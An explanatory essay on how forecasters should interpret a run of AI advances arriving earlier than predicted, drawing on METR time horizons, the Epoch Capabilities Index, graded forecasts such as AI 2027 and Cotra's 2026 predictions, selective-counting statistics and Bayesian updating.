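# Whether a run of early AI advances reveals a trend that should shorten timelines

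## The argument and what a run of early advances could show

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict when AI systems will reach a given milestone, such as doing all the research at an AI company without human help. A forecaster's *timeline* is the set of probabilities they assign to the possible dates of that milestone. During the 2020s, AI systems have often done things sooner than forecasters expected. Some forecasters have responded by moving their dates for more advanced systems earlier, while others have left their dates alone or moved them later. Who is right depends largely on why the advances came early.

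Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made one such move in the spring of 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. A few months earlier, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had explained why he doubted the AI company Anthropic's official expectation of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027.

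Two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, performed well above Greenblatt's expectations on benchmarks and other evidence. He did not think this alone was reason to update much, since models vary and some will be fairly large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, even though he had already seen the earlier two models, and Codex 5.3 and 5.4 probably did too.

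The repeat was only one of Greenblatt's reasons, and he did not say how much of the change each reason accounted for. He had also seen AI systems get through enormous software projects that would take a person months or years, when a program could easily check the results. Claude had written a C compiler almost on its own. Greenblatt's own setup had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on projects he estimated at 3 to 30 person-years. He expected companies to spend much more computing power on training in 2026, with large returns. He also now thought that better scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work) would improve AI abilities more than he had assumed. He had previously expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be a decent amount faster.

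A run of models beating expectations explains only part of Greenblatt's move from 15% to nearly 30%. He thinks the length of task AI can manage will at some point start to grow faster than exponentially, and on software tasks that are easy to check, this seemed to have begun somewhat earlier than his median guess. But he would have shortened his timeline even if it had begun exactly on his median, because his timeline is long due to the chance that any of many different factors turns out much slower than his median guess for it.

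He also counted evidence on the other side. Models still had poor judgment in many domains, and their judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. They did a lot of stupid things when he tried to have them run research projects. He called his numbers unstable, and in the week before publishing he had shifted toward somewhat later timelines just by thinking about the question more.

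### The argument in steps

Without the particulars, the inference goes like this:

1. Several advances arrived earlier than forecasts made beforehand had placed them.
2. Neither chance nor selective counting explains the run.
3. The cause of the run will persist.
4. So the milestone is nearer than the forecaster had thought.

Greenblatt's remark about the first pair of models is about chance. Anyone who gives honest ranges will see some models do better than expected. A second miss in the same direction is stronger evidence of a trend than the first, but how much stronger depends on how closely the two are linked. Opus 4.6 is hardly independent of Opus 4.5, which the same company released a few months earlier.

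Selective counting is harder to rule out, because people remember and share the advances that startled them. A useful corrective is to write down everything, including what came on time or late. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, did roughly this for himself in July 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Wiblin hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He found five things that pointed to an earlier date:

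- useful AI agents, about a year before he might have guessed
- the revenue of AI companies
- Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its own research
- a jump in capability with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos
- a lower cost than he had believed for letting models think longer

He judged an original result in mathematics to be ambiguous. The length of task that AI could complete had grown about as fast as he expected. AI remained worse than he had hoped at messy real-world work such as running a café, which pointed to a later date. On balance, he moved his forecast about one year earlier. Reporting only his five favourable items would make the year look like an unbroken run of early advances. Even those five were not all separate surprises, since useful agents are presumably a large part of what the customers were paying for.

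The premise that the cause will persist gets less attention than it deserves. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on one widely watched measure of progress, expected the recent fast pace to fade in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. The commentary still thought the current rate suggested a median of about three years to AGI. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within three years or so. Wiblin expects the constraint to bind by about 2030, when AI will be using a huge fraction of all the chips made. A cause that lasts three years is enough to bring forward a milestone two years away, but it has much less effect on one fifteen years away.

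The last step also tacitly assumes that the early advances are progress toward the milestone. Greenblatt's most striking evidence concerned software that a program can check easily, and he thought that little current AI research work is of this kind. His first-pass estimate was that very high performance on such software would give a moderate speed-up before companies got stuck on something else. But he thought the effect could be larger, partly because much progress comes from fairly uninteresting engineering.

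### What a timeline says

Forecasters often give a single year, usually the median, by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have happened. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much this leaves out. His main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord suggests that most people who hear "four years" take it to mean something like three to five. Ord's own distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

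The form of a forecast affects how large a change in it appears. Greenblatt reported a probability by a fixed date, which can nearly double while most of the distribution stays where it was. After his update, he still thought full automation by the end of 2028 was much less likely than not. Wiblin reported a shift in years, and the two had slightly different milestones in mind, so we can't tell from their figures who moved further.

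The gap between the median dates for two milestones can also be longer than the median wait between them. Greenblatt's medians for two successive milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a median wait of only about 1.75 years if the earlier one happens before 2035. This is partly because each step has some chance of taking very long, which pushes the later median further out when the steps are added together.

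### Two measures of progress

Judging whether advances came early or progress sped up requires a measure of how capable AI is. Most of the evidence on this question comes from two such measures.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and a model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

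The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The people METR timed had little prior knowledge of the project, as a new hire would, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that someone who knew the work well would often need less time. Horizons can also be very different for other kinds of work. In a later METR note (2026), one of the original study's main authors puts those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter. The author also stresses how uncertain the estimates are. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so we may learn very little from one model landing above a forecast. The author trusts the slope across many models more than the value for any one model. By May 2026 METR was also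 marking estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, because its suite had too few tasks that long.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is broader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, computes it from scores on 41 benchmarks, estimating the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. A model gets a higher score for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same one, and to track progress after any single benchmark has become too easy. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, for its models.

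An ECI score is an abstract number, which makes trends in it hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. Ten points gained in 2026 need not be the same advance as ten points gained in 2023, and a line that bends upwards on this scale might be straight on another. Like the time horizon, the index can only cover what somebody has turned into a scoreable test, so neither measure includes the café.

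### Bias, a jump or a faster rate

If chance and selection don't explain a run of early advances, the run could show at least three things, each of which would change the forecast date by a different amount.

**Forecast bias.** Progress may have kept its old pace while forecasts erred in one direction. Wiblin's account of late 2025 fits this quite well. On his reading, the ECI had climbed at a steady pace since September 2024, while commentators kept predicting that AI progress was about to stall. Useful agents then surprised him and most other people, though he later wondered whether the only real surprise was that everyone had been so surprised. Greenblatt found a more specific error in his own published predictions. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's suite, but the gap now looked closer to 20 times.

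A forecaster who finds such a bias should correct it, but his date for the milestone moves only as much as the bias affected it. If he assumed too slow a pace throughout, the date moves much closer. If he was wrong only about easily checked software, and based his date on how slowly AI learns to handle messy work, the date may barely move.

Even an unbiased forecaster may have to make a large update, because he will sometimes meet evidence that he had rightly thought unlikely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that anyone who made a major update after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic must have made a mistake earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) That seems too strong as a general rule, and METR had seen internal data that outsiders had not. Mowshowitz's better argument is that people inside the companies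 had been saying the same thing in public for some time.

Early advances may reflect a **one-off jump**, in which capability rises suddenly and then progress continues at its old rate. Wiblin interpreted Mythos this way. On Anthropic's index, it seemed to deliver six months of progress in three, and over the next two months its successor improved at about the old pace. He attributed the jump to Anthropic training a much bigger model from scratch, earlier than past trends would have suggested, but stressed that his interpretation rested on two data points. A jump of this kind brings a milestone closer by a fixed amount, here three months, however far away the milestone was. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, as companies train new and larger models. But if the long-run trend already includes earlier jumps of this kind, extrapolating it accounts for future ones, and a forecaster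 should not add them again.

If early advances reflect **a faster rate** of progress, every later stretch also takes less time, so the more progress remains, the more time is saved. A doubled rate that lasts would halve the remaining wait. METR's November report suggests a faster rate, at least for Anthropic. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

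When a model beats a forecast, biased forecasts, a one-off jump and a faster rate of progress all look much the same, but later models help tell them apart. If only the forecasts were off, later models stay on the old trend. After a one-off jump, they run parallel to the old trend at a higher level, and with a faster rate they rise further and further above it. More than one explanation can apply. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports that Ord attributes part of the rise METR measured to a one-off jump from the Mythos training run, but still finds some increase in the rate. Greenblatt had expected much less of a speed-up in 2026, even after his spring revision. Rodriguez reports that he now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

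## How surprises are measured, and which forecasts came in early or late

To know whether several advances arrived early, we need forecasts written down beforehand, because memories of what we expected are unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, answered a survey in December 2024 about what AI would do in 2025, and a year later she scored her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark and much too little revenue. This is the opposite of the conventional view, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. Cotra felt that she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but she couldn't check because she had recorded no clear predictions.

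A written forecast can still mislead if it starts from a wrong number. Cotra predicted that the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (December's revenue times twelve) would rise from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion. But she thinks she multiplied the survey's 2024 figure by a growth factor to get her forecast, and a friend who looked into it put 2024 revenue nearer to $6.4 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, which would roughly halve the miss.

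### Why a percentile says more than "early"

If a forecaster gives a range, we can measure how surprising the outcome was as well as which way the forecast missed. The measure is the outcome's percentile, which is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 hours and her 80th percentile around 40 hours. A result of 25 hours would be above her median but hardly surprising. She gave a result of 40 hours or more about a one-in-five chance.

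When a forecaster is well calibrated, the outcomes of many questions spread evenly across the percentiles of their forecasts, so half land above the median and a tenth land above the 90th percentile. One result above the 90th percentile therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, but three out of ten probably do.

A median alone doesn't allow any of this. Cotra also forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of 2026, up from 154 when she wrote, but she gave no range. If the top score is 172 at the end of the year, it will have beaten her median by three points, or a bit over two months of progress at the pace she described, but we won't know whether she would have found that surprising.

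The direction is reversed for forecasts of dates, because an early arrival falls at a low percentile. Forecasters who say that progress is running "at the 90th percentile" of their old timelines presumably mean the fast end. But the phrase doesn't specify the milestone, the version of the timelines, or whether they are comparing the old forecast with an outcome or only with their new opinion.

Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had put about 4% on AI progress accelerating the way it did in 2026. It is unclear what the 4% covered. If it was his chance of a speed-up at least that large, the outcome landed at about the 96th percentile of his forecast. If it was his chance of one particular scenario among many, it doesn't give a percentile, because any single detailed scenario is unlikely.

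Cotra's best-known work, a 2020 report called Biological Anchors, estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when companies could afford it. Its dates centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Because AGI hasn't arrived, this compares what forecasters thought in 2020 with what they think now, though it is easy to mistake the difference for a surprise beyond the 90th percentile.

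Some of the report's inputs can be checked against later measurements. Cotra expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. Her figure came mainly from one paper about an older image-recognition task, and she had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the estimate for AGI was 2030. A single bad input therefore accounts for most of a gap of about twenty years.

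### Forecasts that came in early

Cotra's time-horizon forecast is the clearest recent case in which progress may have come earlier than predicted. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, up from just under five. By early March, Cotra had called her forecast much too conservative in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

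Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon is below her 20th percentile for the end of the year, and it counts as early only because ten months remained. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon to her median of 24 hours in about thirteen months requires a doubling about every 5.7 months. On that path, the best model in February would have had a horizon of about six and a half hours. After Opus 4.6, one more doubling in ten months would reach her median.

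The 12-hour estimate is very noisy. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.5 hours the forecast implied. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally and gave more weight to Opus 4.6's results on the 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, and did so better than most people expected.

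Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. If we extend her January range with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 100 hours lies at roughly the 99th percentile. She had given no numbers beyond the 80th percentile, and she probably thought extreme values were more likely than this curve implies. Still, in less than two months she had moved her central guess to a value that looked very unlikely under her original range.

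We may never learn the exact percentile of Cotra's forecast at which the result fell. She noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, and in March she doubted that her colleagues could build them fast enough. METR has treated estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so its existing tasks can barely measure past her 20th percentile. New tasks would extend the range, but they would also change the mix of work that the horizon describes, making it a somewhat different question from the one she forecast.

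Cotra did not raise all her forecasts along with this one. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. Other forecasters, including some she thinks of as having shorter timelines, told her that 10% seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again and left it unchanged.

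Forecasters also underestimated rapid progress earlier in the decade. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the outcome 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome 67.5%. The best score on a video-recognition benchmark was slightly above the forecast. The fourth benchmark tested adversarial robustness, which is how well a model classifies images subtly altered to fool it. The best score there was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

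Three of the four outcomes were above the forecast, but the margins matter more than the count. The MATH result beat its forecast by nearly 38 points, and the video result by only about two. The one result that fell below its forecast was also on a different kind of task. The contest is good evidence that forecasters in 2021 underestimated language models, but much weaker evidence that they underestimated AI in general.

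In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main competition for secondary-school students. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. They gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores at gold-medal level. The result was less surprising to the experts, but both groups had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon.

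An AI advance can arrive early without speeding up the other advances a forecaster expected to come with it. In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop, which he later reviewed with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted a strong AI player of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, for 2025, because he expected companies to get useful agents by training language models on games. The player, Cicero, came three years early, in 2022, although it was competitive only against people who didn't know they were playing an AI. Useful agents still came in 2025, as he had predicted, but from training on coding, mathematics and web research.

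The same story put American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, and they came in 2022. Kokotajlo also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. But new chip factories opened more slowly than he expected, and the chip shortage got worse in 2024, when he had expected it to ease. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political camps, and he thinks he was probably just wrong about this. We can sort these developments into early and late, but we can't give any of them a percentile because he attached no probabilities to his predictions.

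### AI 2027, graded three times

Kokotajlo's better-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and then speeds up its own development until it is far more capable than any human. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario's first months with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It turned each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it judged that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, though it thought most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

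The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. They grouped them by subject and then averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors used groups because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, and they didn't want one input to count for so much. Grouping seems reasonable, but someone who preferred to average the predictions individually could report the same year as only a little slow.

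The worst miss among the benchmarks was on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software. Scores stood at 72% when the authors made their prediction, and they expected 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score they found was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits the same model with 80% in August, and describes the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached at the end of September as remarkably close to the target. The gap between 74.5% and 80% probably comes from how the model is run, since companies often publish a second, higher score for a setting in which the model makes several attempts and picks one. If a forecasting question doesn't specify which kind of score counts, the same model can make a forecast look badly wrong or nearly right.

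Whether a forecast looks early or late also depends on when it is checked. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* found that AI agents were progressing more slowly than the scenario had forecast. By the end of September, a new high score on a test of computer use had passed the scenario's figure for August, about a month late. Companies release models every few months, so progress can look well behind a forecast just before a release and roughly on schedule just after it.

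The result for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. The authors found that METR's horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the model behind the scenario. But the graph they had originally published contained an error and showed a steeper path, and progress ran at only 0.66 times the pace in that graph.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than the scenario had it. The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the people developing it. The AI Futures authors had since concluded that AI was helping less at the start of 2025 than they had thought when they wrote the scenario. One of them said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was the main reason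 for the low grade. A good part of the shortfall therefore concerns the starting point, as with Cotra's revenue forecast.

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August and put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace; Kokotajlo used 75%. The grade was higher than in February. AI may have caught up a little, but the grading method had also changed. The update dropped older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. It also estimated uplift inside and outside the companies separately. Without a grade for the same questions on both dates, we can't say how much of the rise came from faster progress.

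By November, uplift, the measure with the lowest grade in February, had moved ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz relays that after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland wrote that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The five-month figure is far from exact, because METR would not have been surprised by anything from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold rate of progress.

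All these grades measure progress against a scenario that most of its authors thought too fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggests reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo kept it centred on 2027 because that was still his most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were mostly later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. According to the August assessment, if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding, a slightly weaker milestone, would arrive in mid-2027. Progress can therefore be 25% slower than in *AI 2027* and still much faster than Lifland expected.

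### Work that nobody made into a forecast

Messy real-world work is the usual example of an AI capability arriving later than expected. Wiblin counted it as perhaps his only major negative update of 2026. Neither he nor most other people recorded a percentile for it, so we have to judge from how well the systems do now.

Wiblin describes several trials, some much closer to real work than others. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Over a year, the amount models finished with rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. In the AI Village, where models carry out projects in the real world, they raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended.

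The company Andon Labs went furthest and put AI in charge of two real businesses. At a café in Stockholm, the AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes failed to order food, and it bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of the other business, a shop in San Francisco, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin points out that most new cafés opened by people also go out of business.

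Performance is clearly poor but improving. It is much harder to say whether it is improving more slowly than Wiblin or anyone else should have expected. A tenfold rise in the vending business's final balance over a year can't be compared with a doubling of the time horizon, because the two have no common unit. Wiblin thinks no existing test can show whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is closing or widening.

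OpenAI's GDPval is a scoreable test of professional work, made up of well-defined computer tasks from 44 occupations. When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, which might be more generous than the people who did the original grading. A bigger problem is that writing clear instructions for a task removes much of what makes a job messy. Forecast questions need clear instructions too, so they mostly cover the work AI learns fastest.

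### Cotra's ten tasks

Some of Cotra's January forecasts do cover messy work. For each of five subjects, she wrote an easier task and a harder one. She gave about an 80% chance that AI could do the easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored all ten as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Task | Chance by end of 2026 | Cotra's verdict in August |
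|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a short prompt | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet, but possible this year |
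| Make a simple two-hour visual novel from a short prompt | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a text game or visual novel as good as acclaimed ones | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | 80% | Done |
| Write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous |

The last of these forecasts had looked like the most striking one to come true early. Over the summer, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs or counterexamples that a program could check, and Cotra decided that her forecast had clearly come true. When she said so in public, several people objected that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. Her forecast had specified a paper, but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She therefore called it beaten in spirit, but added that it might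 not strictly come true by the end of the year because AI writes so badly.

Later news has sharpened the distinction. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude, working with a mathematician, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same issue calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. If the report holds up, AI has gone far beyond the mathematics Cotra had in mind, but the report doesn't settle whether AI can write up such a result without help.

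She judged overall that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed supports this less than one might expect. She had expected AI to complete about five of the ten by the end of December, four easier and one harder. By 13 August, 60% of the forecasting period had passed. If completions were spread evenly over the period, AI should have completed three tasks by then. If each unfinished task's chance of being completed stayed the same from week to week, it should have completed about 3.7. AI had clearly completed two, probably completed a third, and completed a fourth in spirit, which is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would have seen.

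She presumably also based her estimate on how close the unfinished tasks looked and how convincingly AI had managed the finished ones. Mathematics was well ahead in both respects, games seemed a little ahead, and logistics and video seemed roughly on schedule. She did not think early arrivals should automatically raise her probabilities for much bigger milestones, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. Several people she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish, so other forecasters may have had more reason to be surprised than she did.

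### Selective counting

If a forecaster's medians are unbiased, each outcome is equally likely to land above or below its median. If the outcomes are also independent, the chance that four in a row beat the median is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Someone who sees such a run in one series of forecasts could reasonably start to wonder whether something has changed.

But people follow many series about AI at once, such as scores on dozens of benchmarks, time horizons, revenue, prices, and results in mathematics. Suppose there are 20 independent series of four forecasts each, and each forecast is equally likely to come in early or late. A given series has a 1/16 chance that all four come in early, so the chance that this happens in none of the 20 is 15/16 to the 20th power, or about 28%. There is therefore about a 72% chance of at least one perfect run even when nothing unusual is going on. An article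 about that series could badly mislead its readers even if every detail were accurate.

A run is even easier to find if we can choose where it begins. There is about a 25% chance that a series of ten forecasts will contain four consecutive outcomes above the median.

It helps a great deal to know each outcome's percentile in the forecast, not just whether it was above the median. Under the same assumptions, the chance that four outcomes all land above the 90th percentile is 1 in 10,000. Among 20 series, the chance of at least one such run is still only about 0.2%, so searching through many series is unlikely to explain it. Four outcomes at the 55th percentile are an equally long run above the median but provide almost no information.

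The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If one new model produced all four outcomes, a run of four may be almost as likely as a single early result. If the 20 series also tend to rise and fall together, looking at all of them gives fewer separate chances to find a run, and the true figure is below 72%.

Counting results before a forecast's deadline also favors early arrivals. A forecast that AI will do something by December can come true in July, but it can't fail before January. A mid-year tally will therefore include early arrivals and no late ones, which is misleading unless the forecaster compares it with the number of arrivals expected by then. News of an apparent early arrival adds to this bias by prompting people to check their forecasts. Cotra went back to her ten tasks because one seemed to have been achieved early, but she also scored the other nine, which kept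 her from judging the whole year by that one striking case.

To count surprises fairly, a forecaster first writes a complete list of questions before anyone knows the answers, and gives a probability or a range for each. The questions must specify how the model may be run and who will judge the result. The forecaster then scores every question on dates chosen in advance, and publishes the misses and unclear cases along with the hits.

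The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) meets many of these conditions. Every year the report ends with predictions that can be checked within about a year, and it never edits their wording afterwards. The report grades its own predictions, but it gives a reason for each verdict so that readers can object. Of ten predictions from 2025, it counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its running total is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69, a strict hit rate of 48%.

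The list is a good guard against selective memory, but it can't measure surprise, because the predictions don't include probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be poor for claims the authors thought 80% likely and impressive for claims they thought 20% likely. A hit also doesn't show whether the event came sooner than they expected, and a miss could be an event that came a month late or one that will never happen.

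Grading an essay years later leaves more room for judgment, because the grader has to decide which of its claims count as predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes the grades easier to dispute.

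The survey that Cotra answered at the end of 2024 comes closer to what we need, because the organisers fixed the questions beforehand and asked all respondents the same ones. The questions ranged from benchmarks and company revenue to public opinion. According to AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the AI companies by about a factor of two. Cotra's own answers had the same pattern, with one large exception on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after she registered her answers, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the best score on it from about 2% to about 24%. Most of the benchmarks in the survey came in late, but somebody who remembered only FrontierMath and revenue would have thought that AI advanced faster than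 forecast in 2025.

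## What several surprises should do to a belief

A forecaster who has counted surprises fairly still has to decide how far to change her mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

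Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the claim that AI progress is faster than her model predicts, either because the rate has risen or because she had it wrong all along. She thinks any given advance has a 60% chance of arriving early if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so each early advance has a likelihood ratio of 3 and triples her odds. Her odds start at 1 to 9. They rise to 3 to 9 (25%) after one early advance, 9 to 9 (50%) after two, and 27 to 9 (75%) after three.

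Each advance triples her odds, but the first raises her probability by 15 points and the second by 25, because evidence of a given strength moves a probability most when that probability is near 50%. If she had started at 2%, the first surprise would have taken her only to 6%, the second to 16% and the third to 36%. A forecaster can therefore change her estimate little after one surprise and much more after the next without being inconsistent, as Greenblatt roughly did in early 2026.

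*How to compute the probability you are flipping a trick coin* has a more extreme example, in which someone sees a coin land heads again and again. After five heads they can still be confident that the coin is normal. Their suspicion rises sharply at around ten, and by twenty they can be confident that it isn't normal, even though the twentieth head is no stronger evidence than the first.

A forecaster can safely make little of the first surprise only if she still counts it as evidence when later ones arrive. If she judges every early advance on its own and then goes back to 10%, she will reach 25% each time and never go higher.

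Advances that don't come early are evidence too. In the example, each one has a likelihood ratio of 40% to 80%, or one half. Three early advances and three others would leave her at about 27%. If she counted only the early ones, she would mistakenly arrive at 75%.

### When the surprises share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the advances are independent once we fix whether progress is faster. Faster progress would tend to make them come early together, which is the pattern the forecaster is looking for and doesn't violate this condition, but any other link between the advances would violate it.

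Suppose one new training method produced all three advances. Once it had produced the first, the other two were going to come early whether or not the forecaster's model was too slow in general, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Together, the three advances are only slightly stronger evidence than one, so she should stay near 25%.

Most real cases lie in between. As a simple model, suppose each later result has some chance of repeating the first because both have the same cause. Otherwise, it is an independent result with the same 60% or 20% chance of being early as before.

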